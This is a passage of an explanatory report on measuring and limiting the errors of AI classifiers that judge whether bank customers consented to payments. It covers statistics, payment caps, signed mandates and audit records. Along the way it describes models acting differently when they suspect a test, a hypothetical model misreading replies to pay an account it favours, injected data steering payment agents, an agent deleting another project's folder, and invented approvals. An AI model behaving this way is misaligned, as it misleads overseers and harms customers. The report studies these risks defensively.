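Anthropic's 17% miss rate came from nine misses in 52 overeager actions. A different 52 would probably have given a different figure, and a confidence interval shows how different the true rate could plausibly be. For small samples, a common choice is the Wilson interval. With p as the observed rate, n as the number of cases and z = 1.96 for 95% confidence, it is:

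[p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n)

Putting in p = 9/52 and n = 52 gives 0.196 ± 0.102, or roughly 9% to 30%.

Narrowing the interval to about two points on either side would take around 1,400 such cases. If only 2% of a bank's requests lack consent, readers would have to go through about 70,000 ordinary requests to find that many.

#### No errors is not a rate of zero

If the classifier's true error rate is p, the chance that it makes no errors in n cases is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting that chance to 5% and solving for p gives a 95% upper bound on the error rate of about 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. With no errors in 300 cases, the bound is about 1%.

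The 300 cases used to measure the false consent rate must all come from users who did not consent. The bank would expect only about six such cases in 300 ordinary requests. If the model made no errors on those six, its false consent rate could still be as high as 39%.

The cases must also be independent. The two perfect configurations in AuthorizationPairs made no errors on 80 forbidden contexts, which gives an upper bound of about 3.7% on the error rate. But those contexts come from 40 scenarios, two from each. If a model gets both contexts right when it understands the scenario and otherwise gets both wrong, there are only 40 independent cases, and the bound is about 7%.

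#### Correcting for an imperfect judge

Having people read 70,000 conversations is expensive, so a bank may have another model judge which past payments were unauthorised. The judge also makes errors, so the share of payments it flags is not the true share of unauthorised payments. Its sensitivity is the share of unauthorised payments that it flags, and its specificity is the share of authorised payments that it does not flag.

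If θ is the true share of unauthorised payments, the judge flags:

flagged = θ × sensitivity + (1 − θ) × (1 − specificity)

Solving for θ gives the Rogan-Gladen correction, which comes from epidemiology:

θ = (flagged + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Suppose the judge flags 5% of payments, with a sensitivity of 0.8 and a specificity of 0.97. Then θ is 0.02/0.77, or about 2.6%. In 10,000 payments, 260 are unauthorised, and the judge flags 208 of them. It also wrongly flags 292 of the 9,740 authorised payments. Most of its 500 flags are therefore wrong, and the uncorrected rate of 5% is nearly twice the true rate.

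The correction matters most when the true rate is low. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used it for a model that judged whether two peer reviews made the same criticism. The model had an estimated sensitivity of 87.1% and an estimated specificity of 96.8%. With those values, the correction lowers a raw rate of 5% to about 2% but hardly changes a raw rate of 20%.

The bank has to estimate the judge's sensitivity and specificity from human-labelled payments, and those estimates are uncertain too. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) gives an interval that includes this uncertainty. If the bank checked the judge on 100 unauthorised and 500 authorised payments, the interval around 2.6% would run from about 0.3% to 4.5%. Nearly all of that width comes from uncertainty about the specificity, because a small error in the false-alarm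 rate applies to thousands of authorised payments. Authorised payments are easier to find, so the bank could label 3,000 of them instead of 500, which would narrow the interval to about 1.6% to 3.6%.

*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns against applying the correction indiscriminately. As the judge gets weaker, the denominator shrinks and the uncertainty grows quickly. If the same judge flagged only 2% of payments, the formula would return a negative rate, which is impossible. The correction also assumes that the judge performs equally well on the labelled payments and on everyday ones. If the bank tests the judge on blatant refusals, it will overestimate the sensitivity and report too few unauthorised payments.

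The bank still needs a reference standard. Lee and colleagues assume that the people labelling the cases agree or have a procedure for settling disagreements, so the corrected 2.6% depends on how accurate their labels are. The bank also can't rely on the consistency of the judge's scores alone. According to *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (2026), consistency statistics don't describe the judge itself unless the tester also has correct labels or varies the wording of the instructions.

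### Did the user understand?

Agreement doesn't prove understanding, so the bank has to measure understanding separately. Medicine has dealt with this problem longer than software has, because doctors and researchers need informed consent.

They test understanding in two main ways. A comprehension test consists of fixed questions with known answers. In teach-back, the patient explains the information in their own words, and the clinician corrects any mistakes and asks again.

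Comprehension tests show that a signed consent form is weak evidence of understanding. *Participants' understanding of informed consent in clinical trials over three decades* (Tam et al., 2015) pooled about a hundred studies. Around three-quarters of participants understood that they could leave the trial at any time, but only about half understood that their treatment was chosen by chance. A gate that treated consent as proof that participants understood this would have been wrong about nearly half of them.

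Having people repeat the information seems to help a little. In *Enhancement of surgical informed consent by addition of repeat back*, Fink and colleagues (2010) randomly assigned patients awaiting operations to ordinary consent or to consent that also required them to repeat back the key facts. On a later test, the repeat-back group averaged about 71% and the others about 68%. So people may forget some of the facts even after repeating them correctly.

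Both methods can mislead. A comprehension test covers only what its writers thought to ask, and a patient can repeat "one in a hundred" without understanding the risk. Teach-back also changes the patient's understanding while measuring it. If the clinician keeps correcting the patient until the explanation is right, everybody passes, so only the first attempt shows how many patients understood before any correction.

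For the rent payment, the bank could ask a random sample of users to state the total before it sends the money, and count only their first answers. If 120 of 400 users who said "yes" get it wrong, then 30% agreed without knowing the total, with a confidence interval of roughly 26% to 35%. An explanation in the user's own words would reveal more than a number, but a model would probably have to grade it, and that model could also misread what the user meant.

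### When the model suspects a test

The arithmetic so far depends on a classifier behaving the same way in tests as with customers. Recent models often recognise when they are being tested, an ability researchers call evaluation awareness. IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness* reports that Claude Opus 4.6 correctly identified evaluations 80% of the time in tests by the UK AI Security Institute.

If the model acts differently when it suspects a test, a measured error rate mostly describes its behaviour under suspicion. Suppose the measured false consent rate is 2%, and the model suspected a test in 80% of the cases. Its rate could be 1% when it suspected a test and 6% when it didn't, since 0.8 × 1% + 0.2 × 6% = 2%. If it never suspected a test in customers' conversations, the rate in use would then be 6%, three times the measured one. Suspicion also shrinks the useful sample. In a test with 1,000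 cases, only 200 would measure how the model behaves when it doesn't suspect a test. Even with no errors in those 200, the upper bound on the error rate would be about 1.5%, rather than the 0.3% it would be with 1,000 such cases.

That example assumes a large effect, but the evidence on its size and direction is mixed. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports a quick experiment, which its author calls tentative, on tasks that tempted models to cheat. When peralice added one line to say that the environment measured agents' behaviour, Claude Fable 5.2's cheating fell from 34% to 7%, while the previous version's fell only from 57% to 53%.

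In *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, Hsu and Arnesen (2026) of OpenAI found a gap in the other direction. All six models they studied did worse in safety tests than in similar situations from real use. Telling a model that it was being evaluated made no significant difference, but telling it the test's purpose did, and the correct purpose and a false one moved its score in opposite directions. A model might therefore be too quick to find consent if it suspects a test of helpfulness, and too slow if it suspects a safety test.

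Testers can't just set aside the suspicious cases, because models don't always mention their suspicions. Opus 4.6 disclosed that it was aware of being evaluated in only 2.3% of interactions, according to IAPS. Anthropic also looks for suspicion in a model's internal activity. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that 43% of the transcripts from Mythos 5.2's automated audit showed signs that awareness of a test had shaped a substantive choice. It criticizes Anthropic for reporting little about which way those choices changed, or by how much.

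These findings mostly concern agents working through long tasks. A classifier that reads one reply and returns one label has fewer clues that it is in a test, though an invented bank customer may still sound fake. Paired tests help to some extent, because a model that becomes more cautious when it suspects a test will also block more authorised actions, which raises the missed consent rate. But if suspicion makes the model read more carefully, both error rates fall, and the paired tests won't show that suspicion affected the results.

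Another check is to monitor real use. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) describes combining this with fixed tests and adversarial audits. But agents may be getting harder to monitor. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports signs from pre-release tests that several properties making AI systems monitorable are weakening. With a consent classifier, the bank can also replay real conversations. The classifier receives only text, so it can't tell a replay from live use if the text and instructions are identical. An agent is harder to test this way because it acts on its surroundings and may notice that a replayed bank account doesn't respond. Even a classifier could detect the replay if the bank shortened the conversations, replaced customers' names with obvious placeholders or added a line about testing.

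## How can the damage from misreading be bounded?

A bank that knows roughly how often its classifier misreads people can limit the damage in two ways. It can use statistical methods to set the classifier's threshold so that the error rate will probably stay below a chosen level. It can also use structural limits, such as a cap on each payment, to restrict how much an error can cost. The statistical methods work only if users and the classifier behave as they did in the tests, whereas a cap enforced in code holds even if the classifier is always wrong.

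### Limiting the error rate

Neyman-Pearson classification is meant for decisions where one kind of error is worse than the other. The developer sets a maximum rate for the worse error and then makes the other error as rare as possible. *Neyman-Pearson (NP) Classification Algorithms and NP Receiver Operating Characteristics (NP-ROC)* (Tong, Feng and Li, 2016) shows how to do this with any classifier that produces scores.

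Suppose the bank wants a false consent rate of at most 5%. It has 200 replies from users who did not consent, and it has kept them out of the classifier's training data. It then does the following:

1. It runs the classifier on the 200 replies and records each one's score for consent.
2. It sorts the scores from lowest to highest.
3. For each position k in the list, it calculates the risk that a threshold at that score would leave the true false consent rate above 5%.
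4. It picks the lowest position at which this risk is 5% or less, and from then on accepts only replies that score higher.

With n replies and a maximum rate of α, the risk in step 3 is at most:

v(k) = Σ C(n, j) (1 − α)ʲ αⁿ⁻ʲ, summed from j = k to j = n

For the bank, the threshold is the 196th score, so only four of the 200 replies would have passed. If the threshold let ten pass, which is 5% of 200, the true error rate would be about as likely to exceed the limit as to meet it. When Tong and colleagues chose thresholds this way on 1,000 simulated datasets, only about half of the resulting classifiers had a true error rate below 5%.

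If the bank has too few replies, even its highest score is not a strict enough threshold, a problem *Neyman-Pearson classification* (2018) also discusses. At 95% confidence, the bank needs at least 59 replies for a 5% limit and 299 for a 1% limit. The method does not limit missed consents, so a poor classifier can meet the target by sending nearly everybody back to answer again.

Selective classification instead limits the error rate among the answers the classifier gives, and the classifier answers only when it is confident. To set the confidence threshold, the bank takes labelled replies of every kind and counts the errors above each possible threshold. It then calculates an upper confidence limit on each error rate, allowing for the number of thresholds tried, and uses the lowest threshold whose limit is acceptable. In the earlier example with 1,000 users, 773 scored 0.95 or higher, and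 eight of those had not consented. If the bank had fixed that threshold in advance, it could be 95% confident that no more than about 1.9% of the consents it accepts are wrong.

The share of accepted consents that are wrong depends on how many users consent. The threshold let through 8% of the users who did not consent, but those who did not consent were only a tenth of all users. If they were half of all users, about 8.6% of the accepted consents would be wrong, even with the same classifier. A Neyman-Pearson limit would still hold, because it applies only to the error rate among users who did not consent.

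Wu, Yang and colleagues, in *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*, tried selective answering on a related problem. They asked 205 people which personal data an assistant could share in various situations, then trained a system to predict each person's decisions. Its accuracy was 85.1% overall and 94.4% for high-confidence predictions, but these results don't guarantee the same accuracy for the next user. Correctly predicting that someone would consent is also not the same as getting their consent, at least if consent has to be communicated.

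Conformal risk control can limit money instead of errors. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Risk Control*, extended conformal prediction, the method that produced a short list of possible intents, to cover any loss that has a maximum and never rises as the system becomes more cautious. For a euro-area bank, the loss on each request could be the number of euros paid without consent. The procedure is:

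1. The bank chooses a limit α on the average loss per request.
2. For each possible threshold, it adds up the losses that the threshold would have caused on n past requests.
3. It adds B, the largest loss that one request could cause, as if the next request were the worst possible one.
4. It divides the total by n + 1 and uses the lowest threshold that keeps the result at or below α.

A cap on payments also makes the statistical guarantee much easier to obtain. With 9,999 past requests and a loss limit of €1 per request, the past losses may total up to €9,500 if the maximum payment is €500, but only €5,000 if it is €5,000. If the maximum is €50,000, no threshold qualifies, because the extra worst case alone adds €5 per request, and the classifier could not release any payments.

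This guarantee holds only on average over the calibration samples the bank might have drawn, so the result from any one sample can exceed the limit. Angelopoulos and colleagues tested the method on a system that marks growths in images of the gut, with a target of missing at most 10% of the marked area. Over 1,000 random splits of the data, the missed share averaged 9.87%, with a standard deviation of 1.14 points, so many splits must have exceeded 10%. A Neyman-Pearson threshold is stricter because it must meet its limit in at least 95% of samples.

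The loss must also never increase as the threshold rises. Euros paid without consent meet this condition, since a higher threshold only blocks more payments. If the bank adds the cost of asking willing users again, the total may fall at first and then rise, and the basic method can fail badly. *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (2026) extends the guarantee to stable procedures, roughly those whose result would hardly change with one extra case.

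### When new cases are different

All three methods assume that new cases resemble the calibration cases. Conformal risk control needs the calibration and new cases to be exchangeable, which *NL2RCtrl* (2026) defines as their joint distribution staying the same under any reordering. If somebody shuffled the past replies together with the next one, they couldn't tell from the replies which was new.

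New kinds of users can break this assumption. Suppose the bank calibrates its classifier to a false consent rate of 5%, then closes some branches and moves their customers to the assistant. If the classifier misreads 20% of the new customers who don't consent, and they make up 30% of all users who don't consent, the overall rate rises to 9.5%. Updating the model can have the same effect, because the new version may score the same words differently. The bank then has to recalibrate, and collecting enough refusals may take months.

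People who profit from false consent can deliberately break the bound. A merchant could try many wordings of an offer until one draws a polite reply that the classifier mistakes for consent, then use that wording on everyone. The classifier might misread nearly all of those replies, even if such replies were rare in the calibration data. *Non-Exchangeable Conformal Risk Control* (2023) adapts the method to data that are not exchangeable, which may help when customers change gradually. Correcting for someone who deliberately picks cases the classifier gets wrong is much harder.

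The damage would be harder still to bound if the model had aims of its own. It could read every reply correctly during calibration, then misread replies only when doing so would release money to an account it favours. More calibration cases would not help, since the model would read all of them correctly too. There is little evidence that a current classifier would do this, but a model that recognises tests has one of the abilities it would need.

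### Why a low error rate can still be expensive

Even if the error rate stays where the bank set it, the cost depends on which payments the errors affect. Suppose 1,000 payment requests turn out to lack the user's consent, 990 of them for €50 and ten for €5,000. A classifier with a false consent rate of 1% lets ten of these payments through. The loss is €500 if all ten are small and €50,000 if all ten are large, and the expected loss is about €995 if the errors fall at random.

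In general, the average loss per request is:

error rate × average amount + covariance of errors and amounts

The covariance is positive when errors are more common on large payments. In the worst case above, the average loss is €50 per request. Only about €1 of that comes from the first term, and the rest comes from the covariance, which a limit on the error rate does little to control.

Errors can cluster on large payments without any bad motive. People may hedge more when a lot of money is at stake, and hedged replies are the ones that classifiers misread. Conformal risk control with a loss in euros would account for this pattern if it was already in the calibration data, but it would not protect the bank from one that appeared later.

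A cap on how much money each consent label can release would bound the damage. If code limits each release to €500, ten false consent labels cost at most €5,000, regardless of why the model gives them or which ten cases it mislabels.

The cap doesn't stop the model from making more than ten errors. An agent could also split a €5,000 transfer into ten payments of €500, so the bank needs to limit each customer's running total, for example to €1,000 per week. Even then, if one model reads the replies of 100,000 customers, they could together lose €100 million in a week. A limit across all accounts could stop the system much earlier and trigger a review by a person.

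### Caps on amounts and caps on numbers

A cap has to be high enough for every payment the user might want, so it also leaves room for harmful ones. *ActWithin* (Zheng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a finance agent has to make four payouts of 12, 4, 4 and 4 units. Before leaving, the payer approves the four recipients, one alternative for each payout, and a rule that at most one recipient may change. The payer later changes the recipient of the 12-unit payout, but the payment service can't yet verify which change the payer chose.

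A compromised agent can now combine payments from different approved plans. The table shows the most it can send to the wrong recipients under two kinds of cap on the alternatives.

| Cap on payments to alternative recipients | Wrong payments | Total |
|---|---|---|
| At most 12 units | 12 to the old recipient, and 4 to each of three alternatives | 24 |
| At most one payment | 12 to the old recipient, and 4 to one alternative | 16 |

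The amount cap can't be lower than 12, because the payer might want to redirect the largest payout. But 12 units are also enough to redirect all three small payouts. Limiting the number of redirected payments as well prevents this. The remaining 16 units are unavoidable while the service doesn't know the payer's choice, because the agent could carry out one of the other plans in full, and each of those plans was acceptable when the payer approved it.

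The gain from counting is usually smaller than in this example. Zheng and colleagues simulated batches of 16 to 64 payments in which a quarter of the recipients could change. Counting reduced the worst-case loss by about 16% to 17% for one set of payment amounts and 10% to 13% for another. If all the payments are the same size, counting makes no difference.

Waiting can limit the damage further. In Zheng and colleagues' model, a payment carries no risk if it can wait until the service has verified the payer's choice, so only urgent payments need a cap. Like the compromised agent's payment service, a consent classifier often has several plausible plans and no proof of which one the user meant. If the rent is due on Friday and the user replies ambiguously on Tuesday, there is no reason to release the money that day.

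### Delays, forbidden actions and second readers

A bank can also hold a payment for a day after the label arrives, and send the customer a notice with a cancel button that code reads directly. If 80% of customers notice a wrong payment in time, the delay prevents 80% of the loss, but it doesn't protect customers who don't read notices. Code should send the notice, since a model that misread the reply could also describe the payment misleadingly. For actions that nobody can reverse, such as sending a private recording, the delay has to come before the action.

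Some actions should stay locked whatever the consent label is. A bank might require a visit or a separate login to close an account, change the phone number that receives warnings or raise the payment cap. The rule about the cap matters most, because a cap gives no protection if the classifier can remove it by labeling the user as having agreed to a higher one. In the formula for the gate, these rules set R to 0, so the label has no effect. The drawback is that the assistant can't do these things even for users who really want them.

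A second reader offers less certainty than the other limits, because both readers may make the same mistakes. The bank can be sure only that both will err together no more often than the more accurate one errs alone. A second reader still makes sense for payments above a certain size, where missing a few more consents is an acceptable tradeoff.

### Approving one exact action

Bound confirmation removes the classifier from the final step. Franziska Roesner and colleagues proposed a forerunner, user-driven access control, in 2012. An app that needs the camera includes a button that the operating system draws and controls. Pressing the button takes the picture and gives the app permission for it, so nobody has to interpret a separate request. A bank's code could similarly draw a button reading "Pay £900 + £4 fee to J. Smith", taking the details from the stored payment rather than the agent's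 description of it.

*Authorization Closure Graph* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) places the confirmation inside the chat. Before a change, code displays the exact action with all its details and consequences and tells the user to reply "CONFIRM". Any other text leaves the action unauthorised, so "sounds fine I guess" would not release the rent payment. Each confirmation covers one execution, and a changed action needs a new confirmation.

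Users often revise only part of a request, and asking them to approve everything again would be tiresome. The system therefore keeps a graph of linked records that shows what each approval depends on. The records cover what the user authorised, facts from trusted sources, and consequences calculated from the other two. If a user who is booking for two passengers changes the date for passenger B, code cancels only the records that depend on that date and keeps the approvals for passenger A.

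Three types of rule govern calculated consequences. Some consequences inherit the user's existing permission because they add nothing new. Others must stay within a stated limit, so an $80 fare is fine under a $100 cap, but if it rises to $120, the user has to raise the cap first. The rest need their own explicit confirmation. For example, a user who pays for a $348 flight with a $500 non-refundable certificate must approve losing the remaining $152.

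Before each change, the code allows the action if every requirement is met, blocks it if the action would break a business rule that the user can't waive, and otherwise asks for whatever is missing. It checks again just before execution, in case a price or permission has changed.

Wang and colleagues tested this on the airline and retail tasks of τ²-bench. The table compares agents that had the policy only in their instructions with the same agents behind the graph.

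| Tasks and model | Tasks with an unsafe change: before | After | Completed safely: before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airline (50), DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 8 | 0 | 60.0% | 80.0% |
| Airline, GPT-5.6-Terra | 18 | 4 | 50.0% | 64.0% |
| Airline, Gemini-3.6-Flash | 23 | 2 | 50.0% | 72.0% |
| Retail (114), DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 3 | 1 | 86.8% | 85.1% |
| Retail, GPT-5.6-Terra | 15 | 1 | 59.6% | 69.3% |
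| Retail, Gemini-3.6-Flash | 8 | 0 | 78.1% | 82.5% |

The total number of tasks with an unsafe change fell from 75 to 8, and in five of the six settings the agents also completed more tasks safely. When Wang and colleagues dropped the separate approval of consequences but still required approval of the exact action, the number of airline tasks with an unsafe change rose from 6 to 18 across the three models.

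The models ran with little or no reasoning and attempted each task only once, so stronger agents might need the graph less. More importantly, another language model played the user. The results therefore show that the code enforces approvals well, but not whether people would keep reading the display carefully or tire of it and type "CONFIRM" anyway.

### Where interpretation remains

Wang and colleagues prove that each check ends in exactly one of the three decisions, and that an allowed action meets every stated requirement. The proof assumes that the specification, the observations and the approval interface can be trusted, but each of these can still fail.

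Developers write the specification by hand, including the list of consequences that users have to see. If they leave out the £4 fee, a user can confirm £900 and lose £904 without any fault in the code. The observations come from systems such as the bank's payee records, which may be out of date. The interface has to show the account holder the action that will actually run.

Confirmation lets the user block a bad proposal, but the model still decides what to propose. If it picks the wrong Sam from the saved payees, the user has to catch the mistake. After a vague request such as "sort out my bills", a user who sees eight payments that look correct may not notice that a ninth is missing.

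Asking about every action is impractical for agents that make hundreds of small changes. *Options, Not Clicks* (Li, Khabra and colleagues, 2026) describes ConLeash, a system that lets users approve a range of actions instead. It works with tools connected through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for linking models to email, files and other services. When an agent first tries to search a folder, the user can allow access to a single file, the folder around it or something wider. ConLeash then allows later calls inside that boundary without asking, and asks again about calls outside it. Users can also write rules that later approvals can't override, such as "never send files outside /project/".

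Before fixed code can compare a call with the boundary, a language model has to describe where the call's data come from, where they go, whether they are sensitive and what the call does to them. The description takes 4.69 seconds per call, while the comparison takes about eight milliseconds. The model also translates users' rules for the code. In a study, the system correctly enforced 45 of the 48 rules that 16 participants wrote, and failed on vague ones such as "don't touch my photos".

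Li and colleagues also replayed 50 real work sessions containing 291 calls that went beyond what the user had approved. ConLeash caught 278 of them and Claude Code's auto mode caught six. The comparison favours ConLeash because the researchers labelled the calls using its definition of a boundary, while auto mode mainly looks for dangerous actions. Still, some of the calls auto mode allowed could have done real damage. In one session, an agent with permission to work on one project deleted another project's folder.

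### Signed payment mandates

Payment companies are trying to make approvals that a bank or shop can verify later. The main proposal is Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), which uses digitally signed documents called mandates to record what a user authorised. One mandate covers the purchase and another covers the payment. Both contain a code calculated from the same checkout, so nobody can reuse the payment approval for a different basket.

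AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* describes two ways for a user to approve a purchase. If the user is present, they see and approve the final purchase, which amounts to a bound confirmation. If the user is away, they approve limits in advance in an "open" mandate, and the agent later signs a "closed" one for a specific purchase. The shop and the payment services then use code to check that the purchase fits the limits. The screen where the user gives approval, called the Trusted Surface, may not use a language model at all.

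The shopping agent works out what the user wants before it writes the mandate, and AP2 treats the method for doing so as out of scope. If a user says "keep paying my rent", the agent might propose a limit of £950 a month to one landlord, or £2,000 a month to anybody. Either mandate would carry a valid signature once the user approved it. The signature proves that the limits haven't changed since the user approved them, but not that they match what the user had in mind.

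Attackers can exploit the same gap. *Beyond the Mandate* (Aviv, Gandhi and colleagues, 2026) identifies 48 threats to version 0.2 and rates eight as high-risk in at least one way of deploying it. An attacker who can't forge a signature may still plant false information in a product listing or a tool's output, so that the agent prepares a harmful mandate for signing. Aviv and colleagues demonstrated attacks covering all eight high-risk threats on a system they built, because they could find no complete public deployment to test.

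The standards are unfinished. In April 2026, the FIDO Alliance (2026), an industry group best known for its work on replacing passwords, took over AP2 and a related Mastercard proposal for further development. EMVCo, which manages technical standards for payment cards, has released a separate draft for card payments by agents. It would let the companies involved in a payment look up what the consumer had authorised, according to PYMNTS's *EMVCo Framework Targets Consumer Intent in Agentic Payments* (2026). That would be useful in a dispute, but if the model had misread the consumer's instruction, the shared record would contain the same error.

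### What confirmation costs

Every confirmation takes some of the user's attention, and a badly designed system wastes a lot of it. Wang and colleagues built 936 test cases in which permissions or facts changed before an action, and let each method request up to four missing items. Discarding all earlier approvals and starting again led to no unsafe actions, but it reached the right outcome in only 25.0% of cases because it usually ran out of requests. The graph also led to no unsafe actions and reached the right outcome in 91.7% of cases. Reusing old approvals without checking whether they were still current led to unsafe actions in 702 cases.

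People also stop reading confirmation prompts. Only three of Li and colleagues' 16 participants said they read permission prompts carefully, and 13 said they used "Always Allow" just to get rid of them. Most of the 1,053 testers in Anthropic's study approved a clearly dangerous command. If customers approve 95% of wrong payments out of habit, a bound confirmation prevents only 5% of them.

Asking less often may help. With ConLeash, about 42% of calls ran under an earlier approval, and 15 of the 16 participants preferred it to ordinary prompts. They chose "Always Allow" in 46.3% of decisions, compared with 13.3% with ordinary prompts, but each ConLeash approval covered only a limited scope. A bank could release small payments to saved payees on the label alone, under a weekly cap, and require bound confirmation for the rest. Customers would see fewer prompts, usually for payments that matter.

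Requiring exact wording also excludes some people. A customer who types "yes, confirmed" has clearly agreed, but the code ignores the reply. Someone with dyslexia may misspell the word, speech-to-text software may turn it into "conform", and a customer who writes in Polish may not know what to type. Suppose 950 of 1,000 willing customers fail to confirm 1% of the time, and the other 50 fail 40% of the time. The overall missed consent rate is only about 3%, but one customer in twenty accounts for two-thirds of the failures. The bank can offer other ways to approve the same displayed payment, such as a button, a key on the phone or a call to a member of staff. It should also measure missed consent separately for the people most likely to struggle.

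A completed confirmation proves only that somebody pressed or typed something while a particular payment was on the screen. It could have been the customer's child, or a fraudster with remote access to the computer. Even if it was the customer, they may not have understood the payment.

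## How can readings of consent be audited?

Caps and confirmations limit the damage from a misreading, but the bank still has to find out which labels were wrong. In an audit, a reviewer later rereads the user's reply and checks the label. This works only if the bank has kept the records the reviewer needs, and if the reviewer checks enough labels and doesn't repeat the classifier's mistakes.

### What a record must hold

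Suppose the bank's log for the rent payment reads "consented, £904 paid". The log would contain the same entry if the user had replied "yes, pay it", so nobody can tell from the log whether the label is correct. Zhao (2026) proves in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* that if two possible histories leave the same records, and a claim is true in one and false in the other, no sound method can settle the claim from those records.

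A complete record of the rent payment might look like this:

| Field | Entry | Writer |
|---|---|---|
| Number | Request 48,213, with no gaps in the numbering | Gate |
| Displayed text | "£900 to J. Smith today, plus a £4 fee. Shall I go ahead?", shown at 09:14:07 | Chat server |
| Exact reply | "sounds fine I guess, what was the fee again?", received at 09:14:31 | Chat server |
| Channel | Typed in the bank's app after a fingerprint login, and signed with a key stored on the customer's phone | Login service |
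| Label | "consented", with a score of 0.91 | Classifier |
| Model | Classifier version 3.2, instructions version 14, and the full text it received | Model server |
| Other conditions | Payee saved, balance £2,310, daily limit not reached | Gate |
| Action | Transfer £900 to J. Smith, account ending 4471, reference "rent", fee £4 | Gate |
| Result | £904 left the account at 09:14:33 | Payment system |

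An auditor can see within seconds that the label is doubtful, because the record includes the displayed text that the user answered with "fine." The record of a click would need to include the screen and the button, and the record of a phone call would need the audio as well as the transcript.

Verifying the channel a message came through shows that the words came from the user. According to *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (2025), systems often log an agent's calls as if the user had made them. The approvals that Claude invented for Dwyer would look genuine in such a log, but they would lack a signature from his device.

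An auditor can judge the reply without knowing the model version, but needs the version to trace the cause of a misreading and find other replies that the same version may have misread. Rerunning the model is less conclusive, because the model may give a different label the second time or no longer be available. The record should also include the balance and payee details at the time. *Authorization Propagation in Multi-Agent AI Systems* (2026) requires that a reviewer be able to reach a conclusion without querying the live system, which may have changed since.

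Records this detailed are a privacy risk, and *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) warns that a complete log is a valuable target for thieves. In *An Architecture for Auditing Agent Delegation and Interactions*, a proposal to the group that develops internet standards, Kühlewind and Birkholz (2026) suggest registering only a hash of the conversation and keeping the text in a more restricted store. A hash is a short code that changes if the text does. Once the bank deletes the text, an auditor can't redo the reading from the hash.

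The law doesn't guarantee that such records will exist. The EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems to log events automatically, with the first of these duties applying from December 2027. But as Zhao points out, the Act doesn't specify which records would settle a particular claim, and whether an assistant counts as high-risk depends on its use.

### Who writes the record

If one program writes the whole record, an auditor has to trust that program. *Hearsay* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2026) studied records written by the harness, the software that runs an agent. It examined 16 agent frameworks and found none that kept a record an outsider could check without trusting the harness.

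A hash chain, in which each entry includes a code calculated from the previous one, can reveal later edits to a record but not whether the record was accurate when written. Dai and colleagues added a hash chain to one harness, then made the harness omit a reply in 14 runs and invent a sentence in 14 others. The chain passed verification all 28 times because nobody had edited the false records. Records can also be incomplete without tampering. In 19 of 28 runs, SWE-agent, a widely used harness, left out tool calls that the model had made.

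A second, independent record exposes most of these faults. Dai and colleagues kept a separate ledger of the messages between harness and model and compared it with the harness's record. In one test, the comparison caught 64 of 66 alterations and raised no false alarms on 84 unaltered records.

The bank's payment system already keeps a second set of records. Each transfer in it should match one consent record, and a transfer without one needs investigating. The customer's phone could keep a third set, with a signed copy of each message, so that the bank couldn't change a reply unnoticed.

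The signed mandates and receipts in AP2 serve a similar purpose in payment disputes. However, the specification doesn't set how long companies must keep these records, and the records don't include the conversation from which the agent worked out what the user wanted.

### How many labels to check

Checking every label by hand would cost too much, so the bank can check a random share, q. If the classifier has made k misreadings, each has a 1 − q chance of being left out of the sample, and the chance that all are left out is (1 − q)ᵏ. If the auditor recognises only a share r of the errors they read, the chance that none is caught rises to (1 − qr)ᵏ.

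| Labels checked | Errors the auditor recognises | Misreadings needed for a 95% chance of catching at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | All | 59 |
| 5% | 70% | 85 |
| 20% | All | 14 |
| 20% | 70% | 20 |

With 10,000 labels a month, 59 misreadings is an error rate of about 0.6%. A 5% audit will probably catch at least one of them, but it has only a 23% chance of catching any of five isolated errors. It is better at finding recurring faults. If a classifier misreads ten replies a month, the audit has a 95% chance of catching at least one within six months. The bank can then search its records for similar replies, since the same model has probably misread those too.

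The auditor should draw the sample only after the labels are final. The classifier then can't treat audited replies differently, even if it is good at recognising tests, because nobody has chosen them when it assigns the labels.

#### Sampling by stakes

A uniform sample gives every label the same chance of being checked, however much money it released. Suppose the bank made 10,000 payments last month, 100 of them above £5,000, and its auditor can check 500. If the classifier misread three of the large payments, a 5% sample has only a 14% chance of including any of them. The auditor could instead check all 100 large payments and 400 of the rest. The sample would then include all three, and an auditor who recognises 70% of errors would have a 97% chance of catching at least one. The drawback is that a smaller share of the other payments is checked, so there must be 73 misreadings among them,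 rather than 59, for a 95% chance of selecting at least one.

Financial auditors sometimes sample pounds instead of payments. If the bank released £10 million, the auditor picks 500 of those pounds at random and reads the reply behind each. A £250,000 house deposit is almost certain to be in the sample, while a £904 rent payment has about a 4% chance. If M is the total paid without consent, the chance of missing all of it is:

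(1 − M/10,000,000)⁵⁰⁰

This falls to 5% when M is about £60,000, whether that money left in one payment or a hundred. But £50 may matter a lot to a customer with little money, so the bank should still check some small payments.

#### Why refusals need checking

An audit of completed payments can find only false consents. Suppose 9,800 of 10,000 users consent and 200 do not, and the classifier has a false consent rate of 10% and a missed consent rate of 5%:

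| Label | Times returned | Wrong | Checks at 5% | Errors expected in the sample |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Consented" | 9,330 | 20 | about 467 | 1 |
| "Refused" or "unclear" | 670 | 490 | about 34 | about 25 |

Checking the second row takes little work and reveals the classifier's most common error. The bank also needs these checks to calculate the false consent rate, since 180 of the 200 users who did not consent are in this row. Without these checks, a developer could pass every audit with a classifier that rarely returned "consented".

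A company can also profit from missed consents. If a customer confirms that they want to cancel a subscription and the classifier returns "unclear", the company keeps collecting the fee.

### How elections check their scanners

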